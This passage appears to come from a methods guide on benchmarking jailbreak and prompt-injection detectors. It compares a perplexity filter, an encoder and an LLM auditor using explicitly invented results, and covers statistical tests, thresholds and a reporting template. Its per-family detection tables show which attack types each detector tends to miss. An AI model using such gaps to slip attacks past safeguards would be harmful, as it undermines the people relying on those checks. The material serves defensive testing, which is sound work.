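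The change-point gate suits an operator who runs an open-weight model, worries mainly about optimised suffixes and finds the guard model too slow to run on every input. It is a bad fit if the guard must also catch plain harmful requests or role-play. A cascade that starts with a word-frequency classifier works only while traffic resembles the training data. It also needs a first-stage threshold low enough to send nearly every attack to the next stage, and GuardChain's fixed band did not provide one.

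When volume is low or stakes are high, running an auditor on every input is often affordable. Ten thousand inputs a day would cost about $10 at the same price. The delay is harder to accept for an AI agent that reads 50 tool outputs in a row, because checks of 1.25 seconds each add about a minute to the task. A fast detector trained on prompt injections may be better there, if it has been calibrated on tool outputs, not just short public prompts.

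When two detectors both run on every input, the rule for combining their results should depend on how much harm a missed attack or a false alarm would do. Flagging an input when either detector fires makes sense if a flag only sends the input to a human reviewer and a missed attack could lead to a transfer of money. If a flag blocks a paying customer and the protected model would refuse most attacks anyway, it makes sense to require both detectors to fire.

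## A worked comparison of three detectors

This section compares a windowed-perplexity filter, a trained encoder and an LLM auditor for an assistant that answers users' questions and reads their email. All results for these three detectors are invented, but a tester could apply the same statistical calculations to measured results.

### Labels, splits and thresholds

The testers first fix the labels. A jailbreak counts as an attack if the request inside it is harmful, and a planted instruction counts if it is meant to take over the assistant's task. They also record whether each text looks like an attack. Then they divide the texts:

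| Set | Texts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 400 attacks and benign texts | Choose the window length and write the auditor's instructions |
| Calibration | 1,000 ordinary prompts | Set the thresholds |
| Ordinary traffic | 1,000 other prompts | Measure the FPR |
| Hard benign inputs | 900, in three kinds | Measure the FPR on each kind |
| Attacks | 800, in four families | Measure the TPR |

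Each family has 50 distinct requests or planted instructions, each in four versions, and none appears in the development set. The encoder's training data includes other role-plays and injections but no optimised suffixes or encoded text, so the last two families are held out for the encoder.

The auditor answers yes or no, and its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". For a target FPR of 1%, the testers set each detector's threshold to its eleventh-highest score on the calibration prompts, and they change nothing after that.

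### False positives

These are the invented numbers of benign texts that each detector flags:

| Benign test set | Texts | Windowed perplexity | Encoder | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 1,000 | 14 (1.4%) | 10 (1.0%) | 7 (0.7%) |
| Code, misspellings, rarer languages | 300 | 66 (22%) | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) |
| Sentences with words common in attacks | 300 | 0 (0%) | 54 (18%) | 6 (2%) |
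| Protective questions about crime | 300 | 3 (1%) | 12 (4%) | 27 (9%) |

A different sample of 1,000 prompts would give somewhat different counts. The Wilson interval shows how much uncertainty this causes. For a rate p measured on n texts, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The encoder's 10 false positives in 1,000 prompts give an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. The intervals are 0.8% to 2.3% for the filter and 0.3% to 1.4% for the auditor. All three include the 1% target, so the differences in FPR could be due to chance. With 100 false positives in 10,000 prompts, the encoder's interval would narrow to 0.8% to 1.2%.

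The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when a detector flags nothing. For the filter's 0 in 300, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true FPR were certainly zero. Bootstrapping, which redraws the sample many times with replacement, fails too, because every redraw of 300 unflagged texts contains no flags. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated data and recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative for small tests. With 100 data points, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

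For zero false positives, a one-sided 95% upper bound is easy to calculate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 300, this bound is about 1%. Waibl and colleagues give 1.3% for the same count because they use the upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval. Either is acceptable if it is labeled. The bound is very loose for small samples. Young's set of 145 new prompts has only ten benign ones, so a detector that flagged none of them could have a true FPR as high as 26%.

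### Detection by attack family

At the same thresholds, the invented detectors catch these numbers of attacks, out of 200 in each family:

| Attack family | Windowed perplexity | Encoder | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 184 (92%) | 120 (60%) | 172 (86%) |
| Role-play | 4 (2%) | 150 (75%) | 162 (81%) |
| Encoded text | 130 (65%) | 70 (35%) | 148 (74%) |
| Injected instructions | 6 (3%) | 166 (83%) | 122 (61%) |
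| Average | 40.5% | 63.3% | 75.5% |

If all 200 attacks in a family were independent, each TPR would have a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. If the four versions of a request always had the same outcome, the family would contain only 50 independent attacks, and the margin would be up to 13 points.

### Repeated audits and missing verdicts

The filter and the encoder always give the same input the same score, but the auditor may not, so the testers run it five times on every input. It catches 122, 125, 119, 123 and 121 of the 200 injections, and the table uses the first run. The average catch rate has a margin of error of 1.4 points from variation between runs and 6.7 points from testing only 200 injections. Treating the five runs as 1,000 separate injections would shrink the second margin to 3.0 points, but this would be wrong because every run uses the same 200.

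Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows what repetition can and can't do. If a detector catches a given attack with probability x, and its result on that attack varies between runs with variance σ², then the variance of the average over n attacks and K runs is

[variance of x + (average of σ²)/K] / n

More runs reduce only the second term. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs cut the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Extra runs help much less if the auditor nearly always repeats its verdict. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature just to reduce variance, because this can change the average score and turn variation between runs into variation between attacks, which more runs can't remove. The testers should use the same temperature as the product.

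Sometimes the auditor returns no readable verdict, for example because it writes a refusal instead of "yes" or "no". In the first run this happens on 20 of the 200 encoded attacks. The auditor catches 148 of the others, so its TPR depends on what happens to the 20:

- 82% if the testers leave them out (148 of 180)
- 74% if the product lets them through (148 of 200)
- 84% if the product blocks them (168 of 200)

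The table counts a prompt as allowed if the auditor gives no verdict on it. If the product blocked these prompts instead, it would also block some harmless ones. For example, if the auditor gave no verdict on 5 of the 1,000 ordinary prompts, blocking them would raise its FPR from 0.7% to 1.2%.

These choices have large effects in BELLS-O. The smaller gpt-oss model gave no readable verdict on about a quarter of the jailbreak and injection prompts. When Waibl and colleagues left those prompts out, the larger model led it by 18.5 points on jailbreaks. The lead fell to 11.1 points when they counted written refusals as blocks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's FPR on the jailbreak test is 14.4% if stops by Anthropic's safety classifier count as flags, and 3.5% if the testers exclude them.

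### Is the difference real?

The filter catches 12 more suffix attacks than the auditor. Both detectors read the same 200 attacks, so the testers can compare them attack by attack:

| | Auditor caught it | Auditor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter caught it** | 162 | 22 |
| **Filter missed it** | 10 | 6 |

The 168 attacks on which the detectors agree don't show which one is better. McNemar's test uses only the 32 on which they disagree. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 22 to 10 would be a somewhat lopsided result. With b and c as the two counts:

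z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 12/√32 = 2.12

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.034, the probability of a gap at least this large if the detectors were equally good. Other versions of the test give different answers:

| Version of McNemar's test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.034 |
| Mid-p | 0.035 |
| Exact | 0.050 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.052 |

The exact version doubles the probability of 10 or fewer heads in 32 tosses. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of exactly 10 heads from that result. The continuity-corrected version reduces the difference between b and c by one before dividing.

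Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared four versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no real difference. In such scenarios, a test at the 5% level should find a difference at most 5% of the time. The exact test averaged 2.0%, so it is needlessly strict and misses real differences. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. Fagerland et al. recommend the mid-p test, accept the standard formula if small excesses over 5% don't matter, and advise against the other two versions.

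### Attacks that share a request

McNemar's test assumes that the 200 attacks are independent, but they come from only 50 requests. All the disagreements between the filter and the auditor turn out to come from nine of them:

| Number of requests | Versions caught only by the filter | Versions caught only by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 41 | 0 | 0 |

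A group bootstrap takes this into account. The testers draw 50 requests at random with replacement, keep all four versions of each, and recalculate the difference in TPR. They repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the differences gives a standard error of 5.4 points, almost twice the 2.8 points they would get by treating the attacks as independent. The 95% interval for the filter's 6-point lead then runs from about −5 to +17 points, instead of from 0.5 to 11.5, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

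*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. Ignoring this grouping can greatly understate the uncertainty. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that even Miller's correction gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data, so an interval based on ten requests is unreliable.

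A better test would use one version each of about 340 requests. If the detectors disagree on 16% of attacks, about 340 independent attacks would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference at the 5% level. With four versions per request and the same clustering as here, the testers would need about 1,250 attacks from some 310 requests for the same chance, which would take far more detector calls.

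All these intervals treat the threshold as fixed. To include its uncertainty, the testers can also redraw the calibration prompts and reset the threshold each time. Doing so matters most when many attacks score close to the threshold.

### Twelve comparisons at once

Comparing three detectors in pairs on four attack families takes twelve tests. If the detectors were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The risk is smaller when comparisons share detectors, but still serious. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19% of trials.

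The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, here 12, to give a threshold of 0.0042. It reduced the rate in the simulation to 4.2%. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Here is the auditor against its strongest rival in each family, before any correction for shared requests:

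| Attack family | Strongest rival | Caught only by the rival | Caught only by the auditor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | Windowed perplexity | 22 | 10 | 0.034 |
| Role-play | Encoder | 20 | 32 | 0.096 |
| Encoded text | Windowed perplexity | 38 | 56 | 0.063 |
| Injected instructions | Encoder | 56 | 12 | Below 0.000001 |

Of the comparisons in the table, only the encoder's lead on injections remains significant after either correction. It also remains significant after allowing for shared requests. With four versions per request, grouping can at most double the standard error, which would raise the p-value to 0.0040, just below the threshold of 0.0042. The eight comparisons not in the table also remain significant. On the first three families, the test found no clear winner between the auditor and its closest rival, but this doesn't mean that they are equally good.

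Corrections of this kind often change published rankings. In *evalci*, a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine language models' scores on about 14,000 test questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. With many detectors, a mixed model can account for both the pairing and the groups by including separate terms for the detector, the shared request and the individual prompt. NIST reports that such models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

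Majhi and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰ for Mamba's lead over existing guard models on two of their three test sets. P-values this small rule out chance as the explanation, but no significance test can show whether Mamba's training data included the test prompts.

### How the ranking changes

The auditor has the highest average TPR, but a different detector can come first if the operator's needs change. These are the invented times and prices:

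| | Windowed perplexity | Encoder | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 20 ms | 30 ms | 1,200 ms |
| Time for the slowest 5% | Over 35 ms | Over 60 ms | Over 3,100 ms |
| Price per million inputs | $15 | $20 | $600 |

And these are the average TPRs under different requirements:

| Requirement | Windowed perplexity | Encoder | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 1% FPR | 40.5% | 63.3% | **75.5%** |
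| 70% injections, 10% each of the rest | 18.0% | **75.1%** | 66.8% |
| 95% suffixes, the rest shared equally | **88.6%** | 60.2% | 85.3% |
| Equal weights, 5% FPR | 47.5% | **86.0%** | 80.0% |
| Equal weights, 1% FPR, median under 100 ms | 40.5% | **63.3%** | Too slow |

If the other families share the remaining weight equally, the encoder overtakes the auditor once injections make up more than about 52% of attacks. The filter overtakes the auditor only when suffixes make up more than 89%, and that lead depends on the 6-point difference that could be due to chance.

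The encoder also performs best at a 5% FPR. Many of the attacks it missed at 1% scored just below the threshold, while most of the auditor's misses scored near zero, so loosening the threshold helps the auditor less.

A composite score hides these choices in its formula. Suppose a tester takes the average TPR at a 1% FPR and subtracts a penalty for each second of median delay. With a penalty of 5 points per second, the auditor scores higher than the encoder, 69.5 to 63.1. With a penalty of 20 points, the encoder scores higher, 62.7 to 51.5. Neither penalty is more correct, and neither composite shows that the encoder misses almost two-thirds of encoded attacks. For this reason, Waibl and colleagues report detection, false positives, time and cost separately instead of combining them.

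### How BELLS-O handles the statistics

BELLS-O follows most of these steps. Waibl and colleagues report Wilson intervals, use McNemar's test and apply a Bonferroni correction. On the two jailbreak collections with shared requests, they widen the intervals and use a version of McNemar's test for grouped data. With this adjustment, two of the ten jailbreak comparisons were no longer statistically significant. They also ran the content-moderation test five times and found that, for every system, the uncertainty from the number of prompts was larger than the variation between runs.

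The comparisons use the two versions of McNemar's test that Fagerland and colleagues advise against, but this probably matters little, because recalculating the 20 content-moderation comparisons with the standard formula changes none of the verdicts.

Waibl and colleagues' choice of comparisons is a bigger concern. They test only the ten pairs among the five systems with the highest detection rates, and they could pick those five only after seeing the results. On plain requests, Qwen3Guard's leads over two other guard models are significant after a correction for ten pairs. Waibl and colleagues point out that these leads wouldn't be significant after a correction for all 276 pairs.

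The most important difference is that BELLS-O doesn't set detectors to the same false positive rate before comparing their detection rates. Lakera Guard is therefore the only system in BELLS-O's top group for jailbreaks, with a statistically significant lead in detection, even though it also flagged most of the benign prompts.

Waibl and colleagues also compared their results with those from a run about six months earlier. Some scores differed because they had changed their own settings, but GPT-5.2's detection rate on plain requests fell by 4.3 points for reasons they couldn't identify, even though they had requested the same version of the model. Lakera Guard's FPR on these requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because the vendor had updated it. Since a hosted detector's performance can change over time, its results should be reported with the test date.

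### A reporting template

General guidance on AI evaluations only partly covers detector tests. A best-practice document (2026) from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators, explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces draft guidance on language-model benchmarks in general.

The template below includes results on each input as well as totals, so that readers can run paired tests and apply their own family weights. Chandrahas could not run paired tests on the nine models because only their overall scores were public.

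| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version, test date, all settings, and the auditor's full instructions |
| Definition of an attack | Form or intent, and the share flagged in each combination of the two |
| Attacks | Source, number of attacks and number of distinct requests in each family; which families are held out |
| Benign texts | Source and size of the ordinary set and of each kind of hard benign input |
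| Possible leakage | Overlap with training, tuning or reference data; models that wrote or selected test texts |
| Threshold | Target FPR, calibration set, threshold value and treatment of ties |
| FPR obtained | Count, total and 95% interval for each benign set |
| TPR | Count, total and 95% interval for each family, at two or more FPR limits |
| Repeated runs | Number of runs, temperature and variation between runs |
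| Missing verdicts | Number and cause in each set; TPR and FPR if the product passes them and if it blocks them |
| Comparisons | Counts caught by only one detector, difference with interval, test used, treatment of shared requests, and correction for the number of comparisons |
| Adaptive attacks | Attacker's knowledge, number of queries, feedback and definition of success, or "not tested" |
| Time | Median and slowest 5%, with hardware, network and batch size |
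| Cost | Price per million inputs, and the assumed share of time the hardware is busy |
| Interests | Who built the detector, who built the test and who paid for it |
| Individual results | For each input: input and request identifiers, family, detector, run, score and verdict |
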